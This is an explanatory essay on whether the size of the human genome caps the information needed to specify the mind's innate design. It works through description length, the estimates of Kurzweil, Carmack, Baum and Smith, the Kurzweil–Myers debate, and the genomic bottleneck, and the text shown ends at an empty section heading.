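# How much information it takes to specify human intelligence: the argument from the size of the genome and its limits

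## What is being counted: genomes, bytes and descriptions

The human genome, the full DNA sequence found in almost every human cell, fits in less than a gigabyte of computer storage. Every human brain grows from a fertilized egg that held one such genome from each parent, and some writers conclude that the design of a human-level mind cannot take up more storage than the genome. Others answer that a genome cannot produce a mind without an egg, a womb and an upbringing, so its size measures only part of what goes into one. The dispute draws on molecular biology, neuroscience and algorithmic information theory, the branch of mathematics that measures the information in a single object.

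### Genomes and brains

DNA is a long molecule made of two strands. Each strand is a sequence of four chemical units, the bases A, C, G and T, and each base pairs with a fixed partner on the other strand (A with T, C with G). Each position in the sequence, called a base pair, is therefore one choice among four. A gene is a stretch of DNA from which the cell makes a working product, such as a protein. *The average individual genome* (Wright, Beaumont and colleagues, 2026), a survey of about 900,000 people's DNA, puts the number of protein-coding genes at 19,871 and the share of the genome that codes for protein at about 1.2%. Regulatory DNA, which does not code for protein, controls when and where genes are active. *CREdb* (Hartl, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) explains that this control allows cells to serve different functions. A neuron and a liver cell, for example, hold the same DNA but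 use different parts of it. Biologists disagree about how much of the remaining DNA matters.

Neurons are the brain's signalling cells, and a synapse is a junction at which one neuron acts on another. The usual figure of 86 billion neurons comes from a 2009 study of four men's brains. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, reanalysed that study together with a later one on five women and found that the data support only a range of 61 to 99 billion. The brain has far more synapses, nearly 10<sup>14</sup> by the round figure in *Decoding the Architecture of Living Systems* (De Domenico, 2025). Experience changes which synapses exist and how strong they are, so the complete map of an adult's connections (the connectome) contains information from experience as well as from the genome.

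### The size in bytes

For two decades, about 8% of the human genome was missing from the reference copy. Nurk, Koren and colleagues (2022) filled the gaps in *The complete sequence of a human genome* and counted 3,054,815,472 base pairs in the cell nucleus, plus 16,569 in the mitochondria, the cell's energy-producing compartments. Each base pair is one of four possibilities, so it takes two bits to record. The total is 6.11 billion bits, or 764 megabytes at eight bits to the byte.

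Figures for the size of the genome vary slightly. The cells that Nurk and colleagues sequenced had no Y chromosome. *The first gapless, reference-quality, fully annotated genome* describes a gap-free sequence from a Southern Han Chinese man, which has 3,099,707,698 bases, or 775 megabytes. De Domenico's figure of "roughly 0.7 GB" is based on a round three billion base pairs and seems to use the binary gigabyte, which is larger than the decimal one.

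People carry two copies of the genome, one from each parent. Hansen, Dwarshuis and colleagues (2026), in *A complete diploid human genome benchmark for personalized genomics*, assembled both copies from one man, a total of 6.0 billion base pairs, or 1.5 gigabytes at two bits each. But the second copy is so similar to the first that it adds almost no new information. Wright and colleagues find that a person's two copies differ at 2.4 to 3.5 million sites outside the sex chromosomes, most of them involving a single letter. One can record these differences by listing the sites in order and storing the gap from each to the next, which takes eleven or twelve bits per site, plus a bit or two for the letter. That comes to between four and six megabytes. Larger insertions, deletions and rearrangements affect more bases than the single-letter changes, and writing them out adds several more megabytes.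 The two copies also contain almost the same genes. Hansen and colleagues found 25 genes outside the sex chromosomes that were present on one copy and missing from the other.

### Description length

A raw byte count uses two bits for every base pair, even where the sequence follows a pattern, as it often does in the genome. The assembly by Nurk and colleagues, for example, contains 219 nearly identical copies of one unit of ribosomal DNA, a stretch of about 45,000 base pairs that cells need to make ribosomes, which build proteins. Written out letter by letter, the copies take up about 2.5 megabytes. A shorter description would give the unit once, in 11 kilobytes, followed by an instruction to repeat it and a list of the small differences between copies.

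The limit of this kind of saving is the object's description length, or Kolmogorov complexity, which is the number of bits in the shortest program that makes a given machine produce the object. Ray Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin arrived at the idea independently in the 1960s (Bédard 2025, *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*). The machine is whatever turns a description into the thing described, and this report calls it the "reading machine". If U is the reading machine and x is the object, written as a string of bits, then K_U(x) is the length of the shortest program from which U produces x.

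The shortest description of a string is never much longer than the string itself, because a program can consist of the string and an instruction to print it. Bédard proves that no program can compute the length of the shortest description for every string. If one could, a short program could use it to find and print the first string whose shortest description exceeds a billion bits. That short program would then describe the string in far fewer than a billion bits, which is a contradiction. Compressing a string therefore gives an upper limit on the length of its shortest description, but a shorter one may exist.

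The definition leaves open which reading machine to use, and the invariance theorem limits how much the choice can matter. Suppose that U is universal, meaning that it can imitate any other machine once a suitable interpreter stands in front of the program. Then for any other machine V there is a fixed number c such that, for every object x,

K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + c

To prove this, we put an interpreter that makes U behave like V in front of V's shortest program for x. The combined program makes U produce x, and its length is the length of V's program plus the length of the interpreter. So c is the length of the interpreter, which depends on the two reading machines but not on x.

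For very long objects c matters little, because it stays the same while the object grows. Its size in practice is less clear. In a 1965 passage quoted in *Is Randomness "native" to Computer Science?* (Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff, 2004), Kolmogorov expected "reasonable" machines to agree to within hundreds of bits rather than tens of thousands, which is close enough to speak of *the* complexity of the text of *War and Peace*. But the theorem itself sets no upper limit on c. *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* (2008) describes how to build an unreasonable machine by altering an ordinary one so that one very short program runs a long program stored inside it. A machine altered this way could print a whole human genome on receiving a single bit, but an ordinary computer could imitate it only with an interpreter that contained the genome.

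In *Meta Math! The Quest for Omega*, Chaitin offers a highly simplified model in which embryonic development turns DNA into an organism as a computer turns a program into an output. In this model, a living cell in its surroundings reads the genome, and c is the size of the interpreter that would let an ordinary computer imitate that system. Bédard extends the theorem to physical systems, on the principle that a universal computer can simulate any of them, so the shortest description for the cell can be shorter than the shortest one for the computer by at most a constant. That constant may still be big. A 100-megabyte interpreter would add one part in a million to an object whose shortest description fills 100 terabytes, but it would add 13% to the 764 megabytes of a genome. An interpreter of several gigabytes would make the genome the smaller part of the total. No theorem can determine the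 interpreter's actual size, which depends on how much evolution has stored in the cell's machinery rather than in the sequence.

### A newborn, an adult, a particular person

"Specifying human intelligence" can mean at least three things, and the amount of information needed differs enormously between them. The first is specifying the innate design of a newborn's brain, which is the structure present before the child learns anything from its surroundings, including whatever makes learning possible. The second is specifying a typical adult mind, which speaks some language and knows roughly what adults know. The third is specifying a particular person, with her own memories and habits.

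Confusing these targets produces apparent contradictions. *Fundamental Complexity Measures of Life* (2012) estimates that a human brain holds 10<sup>15</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> bits of information, compares this with about 10<sup>9</sup> bits for human DNA (a value from the biologist John Maynard Smith), and calls it a paradox that one organ appears at least a million times more complex than the instructions for the whole organism. The paper resolves this by treating the genetic figure as a deeper level of complexity and the brain figure as the memory of the neural network. Little of the paradox remains once the targets are separated, because the larger number is for what one brain has come to hold, and the smaller one is for the instructions for a brain that could come to hold it. Similarly, the blueprint of a hard disk does not get longer as the disk fills up. The larger number may be too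 high even as a description length for one particular person, since a memory can store the same thing many times.

### The sum of four contributions

Two more facts about description length make it possible to write the whole account as one sum. K(y | x) denotes the length of the shortest program that produces y when the reading machine already has x to work from. And describing two things together costs no more than describing one of them and then the other with the first in hand, give or take a small constant; this is the easy half of what Bédard presents as the chain rule. Applied to a mind, it gives

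K(mind) ≤ K(genome) + K(egg and womb | genome) + K(experience used) + K(laws of physics and chemistry) + c

The reasoning is that someone who had all four items could, in principle, simulate the growth of the embryo and the life that follows, and derive a description of the mind from the result. The blog post *Is your brain more complicated than your fridge?* makes the same argument with two items instead of four. It argues that the information needed to describe a brain cannot exceed the relevant data in the fertilized egg plus the relevant data that came in after conception.

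The egg and womb are counted "given the genome" because some of what they contain follows from it. *On Programs and Genomes* (2011) points out that an egg carries proteins produced from the mother's genome and not the embryo's. But where the embryo has inherited the same genes, the first term already includes the recipes for those proteins. Experience adds to the description of the mind only so far as it leaves a trace on the mind, however much data a child's eyes take in. Physics and chemistry have to be included because development depends on how proteins fold and molecules diffuse, and the genome doesn't contain the rules for either.

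With those terms written out, c shrinks to the instructions an ordinary computer needs to combine the four items and pick out the brain from the simulated body. When a writer gives the genome's 764 megabytes alone as the size of the design, the second and fourth terms are still included in the reading machine, which is why the c of the invariance theorem was larger.

The sum is an upper limit, and may be a loose one, because the first term counts the whole genome, including the information for building kidneys and skin. For a newborn, the experience term includes only whatever the fetus learned before birth.

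### Chance, and the difference between a person and a type

The sum leaves out chance events during development. Molecules collide at random, genes switch on slightly earlier in one cell than in its neighbour, and a growing nerve fibre meets one target and misses another. De Domenico stresses that the genetic programme does not fix a unique set of connections, because this developmental noise adds variation that no one could predict from the genome alone. Identical twins, for example, end up with different wiring despite starting with the same genome.

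Specifying a particular person therefore requires a fifth term, a record of how the chance events turned out. This record would be hard to shorten, because random strings hardly compress. There are too few short programs to describe them all, and Bédard calculates that fewer than one string in a thousand has a description more than ten bits shorter than itself. If, for illustration, chance settled one yes-or-no matter at each of 10<sup>14</sup> synapses, the record would take up 12.5 terabytes, about 16,000 times the size of the genome.

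Specifying a typical member of the species requires no such record, because any ordinary outcome will do. In the simulation, a short program that generates random-looking numbers can replace the random motion of molecules, provided that development does not depend on the difference between real noise and a good imitation. If only a fraction p of runs produced a working brain, the description would also have to single out a successful run, which would take about log<sub>2</sub>(1/p) extra bits. That is one bit if half the runs succeed and about twenty if one in a million does.

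The same reasoning shortens other terms. A typical adult mind requires only some normal upbringing and some workable human genome, not the exact conversations one child overheard or the few million variants that distinguish one person's genome. The fridge post relies on this when it leaves randomness out of its total, along with character traits that could have been different without changing basic mental functioning. Like any estimate based on genome size, its estimate is about the type rather than a particular person.

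## The view that the genome caps the complexity of the mind's design

Some writers hold that, for a newborn's innate design, the genome is by far the largest term in the sum. Its size would then be a cap on how complicated the design can be. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Children inherit the innate design of the brain from their parents.
2. Nearly all the information that parents pass on biologically is in DNA.
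3. A deterministic process cannot add information to its input.
4. So the shortest description of the innate design is no longer than the genome, give or take a small amount.

The first premise is almost true by definition. Human and mouse embryos grow under the same laws of physics and in fairly similar wombs, so the difference between their brains must come from their parents.

The second premise is a biological claim, and the cap depends on it more than on the others. A forum comment, *The DNA can give us an upper bound on the information needed*, defends it by separating what development needs from what carries information. A brain can't grow without the hormones and nutrients the womb supplies, but the commenter doubts that they carry information about how the brain should work. The commenter's main candidate for information outside the DNA is the cell's system for reading DNA. Nobody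 in this debate has measured how much that system would add. One reader, commenting on *mechanisms too simple for humans to design*, an online essay which argues that a human being is simpler than Microsoft Word, would be surprised if the system came to more than one to ten megabytes of computer code, but offers no calculation.

The third premise rests on the same reasoning as the sum: a description of the starting material and the rules that act on it also describes the result. A commenter on the same essay illustrates this with Minecraft, a video game that generates a whole, rich-looking landscape from one short number, the seed. If a player wants a particular useful arrangement of blocks at a particular spot, and specifying it takes 100 bits, the player would have to try about 2<sup>100</sup> seeds to find one that produces it. The rules for generating landscapes are complicated, but they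 don't make the arrangement the player wants any more likely. The commenter thinks the same is true of protein folding, which is hard to simulate but turns random DNA into useless proteins.

The commenter also cites an example from the brain. A malnourished animal burns less energy to keep warm, which the commenter attributes to an innate connection between two specific groups of neurons. Chemistry makes this connection no more likely than a useless one, such as a link from malnutrition to goosebumps. Some part of the DNA must therefore specify it, and a genome of limited size can specify only a limited number of such arbitrary facts.

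The genome's cap on the complexity of the mind's design does not limit learned content. A learning brain may be as deterministic as a folding protein, but it also takes input from experience, which can contain far more information than the genome.

### Kurzweil's million lines and Carmack's tens of thousands

The best-known estimate comes from a talk that the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil gave in 2010 at the Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of technology. Myers, in *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain*, quotes a press summary of the calculation. In the summary, the raw genome is "about 800 million bytes". Removing redundancy and compressing the rest reduces this to 50 million. Kurzweil assigns half of that to the brain and equates those 25 million bytes with a million lines of code, at 25 bytes a line. According to the summary, the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski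 agreed that a million lines might be enough to simulate the brain.

The argument depends most on the sixteenfold compression, which Kurzweil describes as lossless, meaning that the original sequence could be recovered exactly. But Wang's more recent *Genome Bound of Intelligence Hypothesis*, which proposes the same kind of cap, puts the strongly compressed human genome at 580 megabytes, only about a quarter less than the raw count. If that figure is roughly right, known lossless methods cannot compress the genome to 50 megabytes. Reaching that size would require discarding DNA on the grounds that its exact sequence does not matter. That may be justified, but it needs biological evidence. *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, makes a claim of this sort when it limits the meaningful DNA for a whole human to 25 megabytes.

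Assigning half of the genome's information to the brain is also riskier than it looks, because organs share genes. A gene that both neurons and liver cells need counts in full toward the description of each organ. The brain's share could therefore be well over half, even if every other organ's share were too. Correcting for this could at most double Kurzweil's figure, so the compression step remains the larger risk.

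John Carmack, the programmer behind the games Doom and Quake, has used the same argument to predict the size of a program for artificial general intelligence, meaning software that can learn any task a person can. In *John Carmack*, a 2022 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, he said the code would likely be tens of thousands of lines, not millions, and bet that fewer than six key insights were missing. In Dallas Innovates' *Exclusive Q&A*, published in February 2023, he explained that a person's entire DNA holds less than a gigabyte, and that the part for the brain is a small slice of it, "like 40 megabytes, and it's not tightly coded".

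At Kurzweil's 25 bytes a line, 40 megabytes would be 1.6 million lines, so the size of the genome alone doesn't support Carmack's prediction of tens of thousands. He also relies on the remark about loose coding and on his observation that the core code of AI systems such as GPT-3 and AlphaFold was only thousands of lines long. That code is short because it describes how to learn. A trained GPT-3 also contains well over a hundred billion numbers adjusted during training, which Carmack compares to the connections in a brain. His prediction is about the innate design of a learner, which is what an argument from the genome should address, but even short code could be hard to find.

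### Baum's compact program

Eric Baum, a physicist turned computer scientist, offered a theory of why the design should be small. As summarized in NASA's 2004 announcement of a talk on his book *What is Thought?*, the theory is that meaning is the exploitation of the "compact underlying structure of the world", and the mind is the execution of an evolved program that does this. The world is full of regularities, and a program that contains a rule such as "unsupported things fall" can be far shorter than one that lists every object and what happened to it.

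Palermo (2020), in *Book Review*, quotes Baum's estimates that the program in human DNA is about 80 million bits, or 10 megabytes, and, very roughly, that evolution went through 10<sup>35</sup> creatures on the way to human beings. Baum is interested in how small the first number is compared with the second. A program with room to store the right response to every past situation could do well on all of them and still fail on the next one, but a program much too short for that can only have done well by capturing some pattern, which is likely to hold in new situations too. Baum therefore thinks the small size of the genome helps explain why people cope with things their ancestors never met. Palermo notes that this reasoning doesn't depend on the exact figure of 10 megabytes.

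A short program may be too slow to be useful, though. Hsu (2009), in *Eric Baum*, observes that even if all of physics reduced to a compact theory, that theory would probably be little help in designing a jet aircraft, because the calculations would take too long. An animal's brain has to produce answers quickly and with limited memory, so evolution may have kept longer instructions that work faster. The genome would then still cap the complexity of the mind's design, but it would be much longer than the shortest possible description of that design.

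In *What Is Thought?*, a review of Baum's book, Laakso doubts the link between compression and understanding. WinZip compresses files, but nobody thinks it understands them. Laakso expects Baum to reply that WinZip doesn't compress a wide enough range of data into a small enough space, but sees no reason to think a better compressor would understand anything either. The objection is to Baum's theory of meaning, and his estimate of the program's size could be right even if that theory is wrong.

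Baum overreaches in a passage on mathematics that Laakso quotes, where he argues that any new axioms people come up with were already inherent in the DNA program, and so "do not represent genuinely new bits of information". Laakso finds this implausible on its face, and the premises above do not support it, because they concern the brain before it learns anything. A mathematician has taken in decades of information from teachers, books and the physical world, and the size of her genome does not limit what she can derive from that information.

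Baum's book also contains a much lower estimate, which Smith (2006) reworks in *Information content of human intelligence and life* with a newer count of 23,341 genes. If each gene codes for a protein of 300 amino acids, each of which is one of 20 kinds, then specifying one protein takes 300 × log<sub>2</sub>20, or about 1,297 bits, and specifying all of them takes about 30 million bits. Doubling this to allow for regulatory DNA gives 60 million bits, or 7.5 megabytes.

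But many different sequences can do the same job. Baum cites an experiment by Anthony Keefe and Jack Szostak, who found that about one in 10<sup>11</sup> random chains of 80 amino acids could bind ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells. If one chain in 10<sup>11</sup> does what the cell needs, picking out a chain that works takes only log<sub>2</sub>10<sup>11</sup>, or about 37 bits. The total for all genes, again doubled, falls to 1.7 million bits, a little over 200 kilobytes. (Baum's own result was more than four times larger because of an arithmetic mistake, which Smith corrects.)

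Smith calls this a "rather dramatic extrapolation from one data point", since it assumes that no protein's job is harder than binding ATP. But the estimate depends only on the logarithm of how rare working proteins are, so if they were as rare as one in 10<sup>33</sup>, the total would only triple. The doubling for regulatory DNA, which Smith himself calls a fudge factor, is a more serious weakness. Much of a brain's design may lie in which cells make which proteins, and regulatory DNA controls that.

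### Smith's bottleneck

For his own estimate, Smith traces information from DNA through RNA and proteins to cells, the brain and human culture. He counts the bits at each stage and looks for the stage with the fewest. If everything in the design has to pass through that stage, its size caps the design, however many bits come before or after it. He puts human DNA at 5.8 billion bits and the brain's synapses at 2 × 10<sup>14</sup>. He thinks the stage with the fewest bits is the network of reactions among a cell's proteins and other chemicals, which he calls the proteome.

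Smith treats this network as a set of equations, one for each chemical, that give how fast its concentration changes and which other chemicals affect it. Anyone who had the equations and the starting concentrations in a fertilized egg could in principle calculate the growth of the body and the brain, so Smith counts the bits needed to write them down. His smaller model has 33,000 chemicals: one protein for each of 23,000 genes, and 10,000 others. He assumes that two other chemicals directly affect each one. For each chemical, the description has to identify that pair and give the strengths of the effects (48 bits) and a starting concentration (5 bits). The total is 2.4 million bits. His larger model also includes the pieces of RNA that cells cut and join when they read a gene, which raises the number of chemicals to 414,800 and the total to 32.4 million bits.

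Smith considers both totals accurate to within a factor of three. His formula for naming the pairs gives slightly higher totals, 2.7 million and 37 million bits, which are well within that margin. The assumption of two influences per chemical isn't critical either, since assuming ten would raise the smaller total only three- or fourfold. The equations describe the chemistry inside one cell, and Smith treats signals from neighbouring cells as inputs, so the estimate holds only if the same equations also determine how cells move, stick together and form tissues.

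Smith's last step is the weakest. Because human and chimpanzee DNA are about 98% alike, he takes 2% of each total as the "blueprint" for human intelligence, which gives 6 and 81 kilobytes. Both figures are smaller than a 96-kilobyte video game on his list of programs.

This step changes what Smith is measuring to the information needed to turn the design of a chimpanzee into that of a human, written K(human | chimpanzee) in the notation for conditional descriptions. He estimates this at 6 kilobytes. The estimate excludes everything the two species share, including vision, memory, movement and most of the machinery for learning. Smith acknowledges that the choice of comparison is a matter of definition, and invites readers who would choose another animal to rescale his figures. He gives the similarity between mouse and human genomes as 70 to 90%, so a mouse baseline would multiply his results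 by between five and fifteen. Without an animal baseline, they return to 300 kilobytes and 4 megabytes.

Even as a measure of the difference from chimpanzees, 2% is doubtful, because it is a share of DNA letters and Smith applies it to a network of proteins. According to a press release he quotes in a footnote, only 29% of genes code for identical proteins in the two species. If every altered protein behaved differently, 71% of the network's proteins would have changed. Most single-letter changes probably do little, so the true share must be lower, but we can't work out how much lower from the percentage of matching letters. Smith's cross-check also gives a higher figure than his main estimates. He takes about 40 million recorded differences between the two genomes, keeps the 2% that he expects to lie in DNA that matters, and allows ten bits for each. He then halves the result to count only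 changes on the human side, which leaves 4 million bits, or 500 kilobytes. If only changes in coding DNA matter, he halves it again. He expects a further reduction for the bottleneck to bring these numbers close to his main ones, but because the agreement depends on that expectation, the cross-check doesn't independently confirm them.

The published figures range from 6 kilobytes to 40 megabytes, a difference of more than six thousandfold. Much of the spread comes from what each author counts. Kurzweil and Carmack estimate the brain's share of the genome, Baum estimates the size of a program for the whole human, and Smith estimates the additional information needed to get from an ape to a human.

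### The exchange between Kurzweil and Myers

In August 2010, PZ Myers, a biologist at the University of Minnesota, Morris, responded to the press summary of Kurzweil's talk and called its premise, that the design of the brain is in the genome, "utterly false". He argued that the genome holds a set of molecular tools, along with regulatory logic that makes cells respond to their surroundings. He wrote that the brain takes shape through interactions among those cells, most of which biologists don't yet understand. For computer scientists, he compared the genome to data and the organism's development to the program.

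One of Myers's examples was RHEB, a protein of 184 amino acids that plays a role in the brain. He estimated that Kurzweil's compression would reduce it to about 12 bytes. But understanding what RHEB does requires knowing how it interacts with several other proteins, which researchers learned by experiment, not from the sequence. Kurzweil would have to simulate all of development to get a brain out of the genome.

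The 12-byte figure is unfair to Kurzweil, because the code for 184 amino acids takes 138 bytes at two bits per base. His sixteenfold reduction is an average over a genome full of repeats, and does not imply that each gene shrinks that much. The larger point about experiments is sound, but it concerns the difficulty of working out what a description produces, which can be great even when the description is short.

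Kurzweil made this distinction in his reply, which Myers quotes at length in *Kurzweil still doesn’t understand the brain*. Kurzweil wrote that he had never proposed to reverse-engineer the brain from the genome, and that he had mentioned the genome only to rebut people who thought a comparable system would need trillions of lines of code. He also stated the cap more carefully, writing that the genome constrains the information in the brain "prior to the brain’s interaction with its environment".

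Myers was not persuaded. He argued that the amount of information that starts a process does not limit the complexity of the result if later activities and interactions add more. He compared Kurzweil to someone who counts the transistors in an Intel processor and then claims that little information is needed to create operating systems, computer games and Microsoft Word. He added that even a perfect imitation of the processor would not include software such as the game *Halo: Reach*.

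Whether Myers is right about the seed depends on which interactions he means. Kurzweil is right about interactions inside the embryo, where proteins act on proteins and cells on their neighbours according to the rules of chemistry. The third premise applies to these interactions. However intricate the result, someone with the genome, the rest of the egg and the rules could derive it, so the shortest description doesn't grow. Smith's estimate supports this, because it counts the interactions among proteins directly and still comes to only a few megabytes at most.

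Interactions with the outside world, by contrast, bring in information that was in neither the egg nor the rules. In the processor comparison, *Halo* is information of this kind. Programmers wrote it separately, and someone has to load it onto the machine, just as a child has to hear a language before speaking it. Myers is right that the genome cannot cap the complexity of a finished adult mind. But Kurzweil had restricted his claim to the brain before such inputs arrive, and the number of transistors and connections in a processor does limit the processor's own complexity. The comparison therefore refutes a claim about learned content that Kurzweil's reply did not make.

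The neurologist Steven Novella made a better objection in *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010). He argued that, in terms of development, there is no such thing as the brain before it interacts with the environment. The visual cortex organizes itself in response to visual stimulation, binocular vision requires the use of both eyes, and the motor system develops by working against gravity. If he is right, the environment begins to shape the brain before the genome's contribution is complete.

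This refutes Kurzweil's wording, but perhaps not the cap itself. A kitten or a child needs something to look at, but almost any ordinary scene will do, so a description of the typical brain only has to include a short description of one such scene. The environment can therefore be essential to the brain's basic structure and still add little to the length of its description. How much it adds is an empirical question, but Kurzweil assumes without argument that neither the environment nor the egg adds anything. Myers was right that the genome's bytes are not a complete set of instructions, though a long and complicated process of development doesn't by itself make the instructions longer, as Kurzweil argued.

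### The argument from repeated modules

Kurzweil's second argument in his reply starts from the brain instead of the genome. The cerebellum, a region involved in skilled movement, contains a module made of four types of neurons, which he estimated is repeated about ten billion times. He wrote that the cortex has about a billion copies of a more complicated module for recognizing patterns. He conceded that the connections between modules also hold information, but claimed "massive redundancy" there as well.

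If the copies were identical, describing them would take far less information, as it does for the repeated ribosomal DNA. Myers agreed that the cortex repeats similar elements in broad arrays, but wrote that each pyramidal neuron, a common type of cortical cell, is "as unique as a snowflake". He argued that these differences matter and that the genome does not specify them. Novella agreed that one cannot describe a module and then say "repeat 1 billion times", because each copy connects to other regions and to the body in its own meaningful pattern.

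The connections between modules can easily take more information to specify than the modules themselves. Suppose that each of a billion cortical modules sends one long-range connection to another, and that no rule predicts which. Naming each target takes about 30 bits, so the full list takes 3.75 gigabytes, nearly five times the size of the genome. If a rule predicts the targets, the description needs only the rule. Novella grants that something like this holds in the primary visual cortex, where a grid of neurons corresponds to the visual field. The rules need not produce uniform copies. *evolution could encode the brain in dna*, a forum comment, suggests that the genome could contain instructions to copy a circuit from one region to another, or to merge half of one circuit with a second, and so build complicated designs from very few bits.

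Repetition alone therefore cannot show that the brain's design is small, because the design's size also depends on where the differences between copies come from. Differences that follow a rule take little information to specify, and a description of a typical brain can leave out chance differences. Differences that come from experience belong to learned content. Only differences that are innate, meaningful and without any rule would need a long list, and the genome has no room for a list covering billions of modules. Myers's remark that the genome does not specify the differences between neurons fits this conclusion and supports Kurzweil more than Myers intended. But Kurzweil needs the limit on the genome to rule out the long list, so his argument from repetition is not independent evidence for his argument from the genome.

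## The view that the genome holds a compressed wiring plan

A genome too small to list the brain's connections could still hold rules that produce them. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador, the psychologist Gary Marcus and the geneticist Kevin Mitchell each defend a version of this idea. All three accept that the genome is tiny compared with a large brain, but think animals inherit a great deal of ability through it.

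### Listing the connections of a worm and of a person

The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons. A table with a row and a column for each neuron can record the worm's wiring, with a one in each cell where the row's neuron connects to the column's and a zero in the rest. The table has 302 × 302 cells, so it takes about 91,000 bits. In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024) compare this with the worm's genome of about 100 million base pairs, or 200 million bits. The table would fill less than a two-thousandth of the genome, and it would still fit easily with a few more bits per cell for the strength of each connection.

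A list of only the connections that exist is shorter still. Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn*, puts the number of synapses in the worm at about 7,000. Naming one neuron out of 302 takes a little over eight bits, so listing every synapse's target takes about 58,000 bits. Worms of one inbred strain have largely the same wiring, and Zador thinks a genome like theirs can work as a lookup table. But the arithmetic shows only that the table would fit in the genome, and the worm may also rely on wiring rules.

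For a human brain, Zador assumes 10<sup>11</sup> neurons with at least 1,000 synapses each. Naming the target of one synapse takes log<sub>2</sub>10<sup>11</sup>, or about 37 bits, so a list of all 10<sup>14</sup> synapses takes 3.7 × 10<sup>15</sup> bits, or about 460 terabytes. That is 600,000 times the genome's 6.11 billion bits. Uncertainty about the number of neurons hardly matters, because naming a target takes 36 or 37 bits anywhere in Goriely's range. Shuvaev and colleagues make a similar estimate for the cortex alone, the folded outer layer of the brain. They give it 10<sup>10</sup> neurons, whose connections would take at least 10<sup>15</sup> bits to list, five to six orders of magnitude more than the genome holds. This gap between the genome and an explicit list of connections is called the genomic bottleneck.

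As with random strings, there are far fewer short descriptions than conceivable brains, so a genome the size of ours could not specify most of those brains. But we can't infer from this how much of a real brain's wiring is innate. Perhaps most connections follow from compact rules in the genome, or perhaps most depend on experience and chance. Zador uses behaviour to decide between these possibilities.

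### What newborn animals can do

Spiders are born ready to hunt, a colt can walk within hours, and a squirrel can jump from tree to tree within months. Zador doubts that any learning method could produce these skills from so little experience. He concludes that most animal behaviour comes from wiring that the genome specifies, and that this wiring also explains why animals learn other things so quickly.

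His best example comes from deer mice, whose species differ in the length and complexity of the tunnels they dig. Mice raised by foster mothers of another species still dig burrows like those of their biological parents, so the difference cannot come from the mother's example. But fostering begins after birth, so the experiment doesn't separate the effects of the genome from those of the egg and womb. It also doesn't measure how much information digging a burrow requires. Two species could share nearly all of their digging circuits and differ only in a few settings, much as Smith's 6 kilobytes covered only the step from chimpanzee to human.

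Often the innate part is a framework that experience fills in. Rats have neurons called place cells, each of which becomes active when the animal is in a particular spot. A map made of these cells appears the first time a rat pup explores open ground outside the nest, so the tendency to form maps is innate. But the rat forms a new map in every new place and has to learn its content. Face recognition seems to work similarly. Monkeys that have never seen a face prefer faces when they first see them, but they have to learn which face belongs to whom. Zador suggests that human language areas may provide a similar framework for grammar and vocabulary.

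There is also an evolutionary argument for innate skill. Zador imagines one species that performs at 98% of its adult level from birth, and another that starts at 50% and needs a month to catch up. Other things being equal, the first will win, because more of its young survive and its generations are shorter. Shuvaev and colleagues turn this into a small model, in which the chance p(t) that an animal is still alive at time t changes according to

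p(t + 1) = p(t) × [1 − s(1 − c(t))]

Here c(t) is the share of tasks the animal gets right, and s, between 0 and 1, measures how much mistakes threaten its survival. Within several dozen generations, animals with high innate skill replace those that have to learn everything.

The result depends on both kinds of animal eventually reaching the same level. Zador allows that a species that learns can do better if learning takes it to a higher level, as it may when surroundings change within a lifetime. A fruit-eater benefits from an innate tendency to look for trees, but it has to learn where the local groves are. Humans perhaps spend longer learning than any other animal, and Shuvaev and colleagues admit that their model does not explain the long helplessness of young mammals. The evidence from newborns is thus strongest for spiders and weakest for people, and some neuroscientists hold that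 the cortex learns almost from scratch.

### The gene shortage

The biologist Paul Ehrlich drew a much stronger conclusion from the small size of the genome. His "gene shortage" argument is that people have too few genes for them to control much beyond the general outlines of behaviour. On the counts given earlier, there are about five billion synapses for every protein-coding gene.

Marcus replied in his 2004 book *The Birth of the Mind* that the ratio is misleading, because genes do not each specify a separate share of the brain. He compared a gene to a conditional rule in a computer program: IF certain molecules are present in the cell, THEN make this protein. Regulatory DNA contains the condition, and the coding part of the gene specifies the protein. One gene's protein can help satisfy another gene's condition, so the rules combine, and the same gene can help build many structures.

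*The Genomic Code* (Mitchell and Cheney, 2024) describes the classic example of such a rule. The bacterium *E. coli* reads its genes for digesting the sugar lactose only when lactose is present and glucose, another sugar, is absent. The paper adds that this case is unusually clear-cut. Most genes are active to varying degrees, and their activity fluctuates at random, so they work more like the weighted connections of a neural network than like logical switches. This complicates Marcus's picture, but his reply to Ehrlich doesn't require all-or-nothing rules.

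A few dozen genes out of 20,000 could give every neuron in the brain its own label. If each of 37 genes can be on or off in a neuron, there are 2<sup>37</sup>, or about 137 billion, possible combinations, which is more than the number of neurons. But these genes could not set every neuron's connections independently, since that would again require the long list of connections.

Ehrlich's argument therefore rules out a separate gene for each connection, but Zador, Marcus and Mitchell do not propose that. His argument does not settle how much behaviour a set of combined rules can determine. Marcus shows that few genes can produce many different structures, but his argument also requires some of those structures to be brains that do something useful.

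### Wiring by rule

As an embryo grows, each neuron switches on some genes and leaves others off, which gives it a particular combination of surface molecules that act as tags. When a growing nerve fibre touches another neuron, the tags on the two surfaces may attract each other strongly, weakly or not at all, and this affects whether a connection forms and how strong it is. A wiring rule, in this sense, takes the tags of two neurons and gives the strength of the connection between them.

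Such rules save space because they apply to every pair of neurons with the same tags. If a brain had 1,000 kinds of neurons, a table with one byte for every ordered pair of kinds would take one megabyte, whether the brain had a million neurons or 100 billion. Rules can also refer to position. Shuvaev and colleagues give the example of "connect to your four nearest neighbours", which produces a grid of any size. They show that the network becomes more intricate if neurons come in two colours and connect only to neighbours of the opposite colour.

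A grid does not do very much, though. Shuvaev and colleagues point out that researchers already knew simple developmental rules could build repeated modules, like those in the retina and the visual cortex. A spider's ability to build a web, or a rat's innate fear of the smell of foxes, seems to need more specialized wiring. The team therefore tested whether a short rule could specify a network that performs a definite task.

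### A small network that generates a larger one

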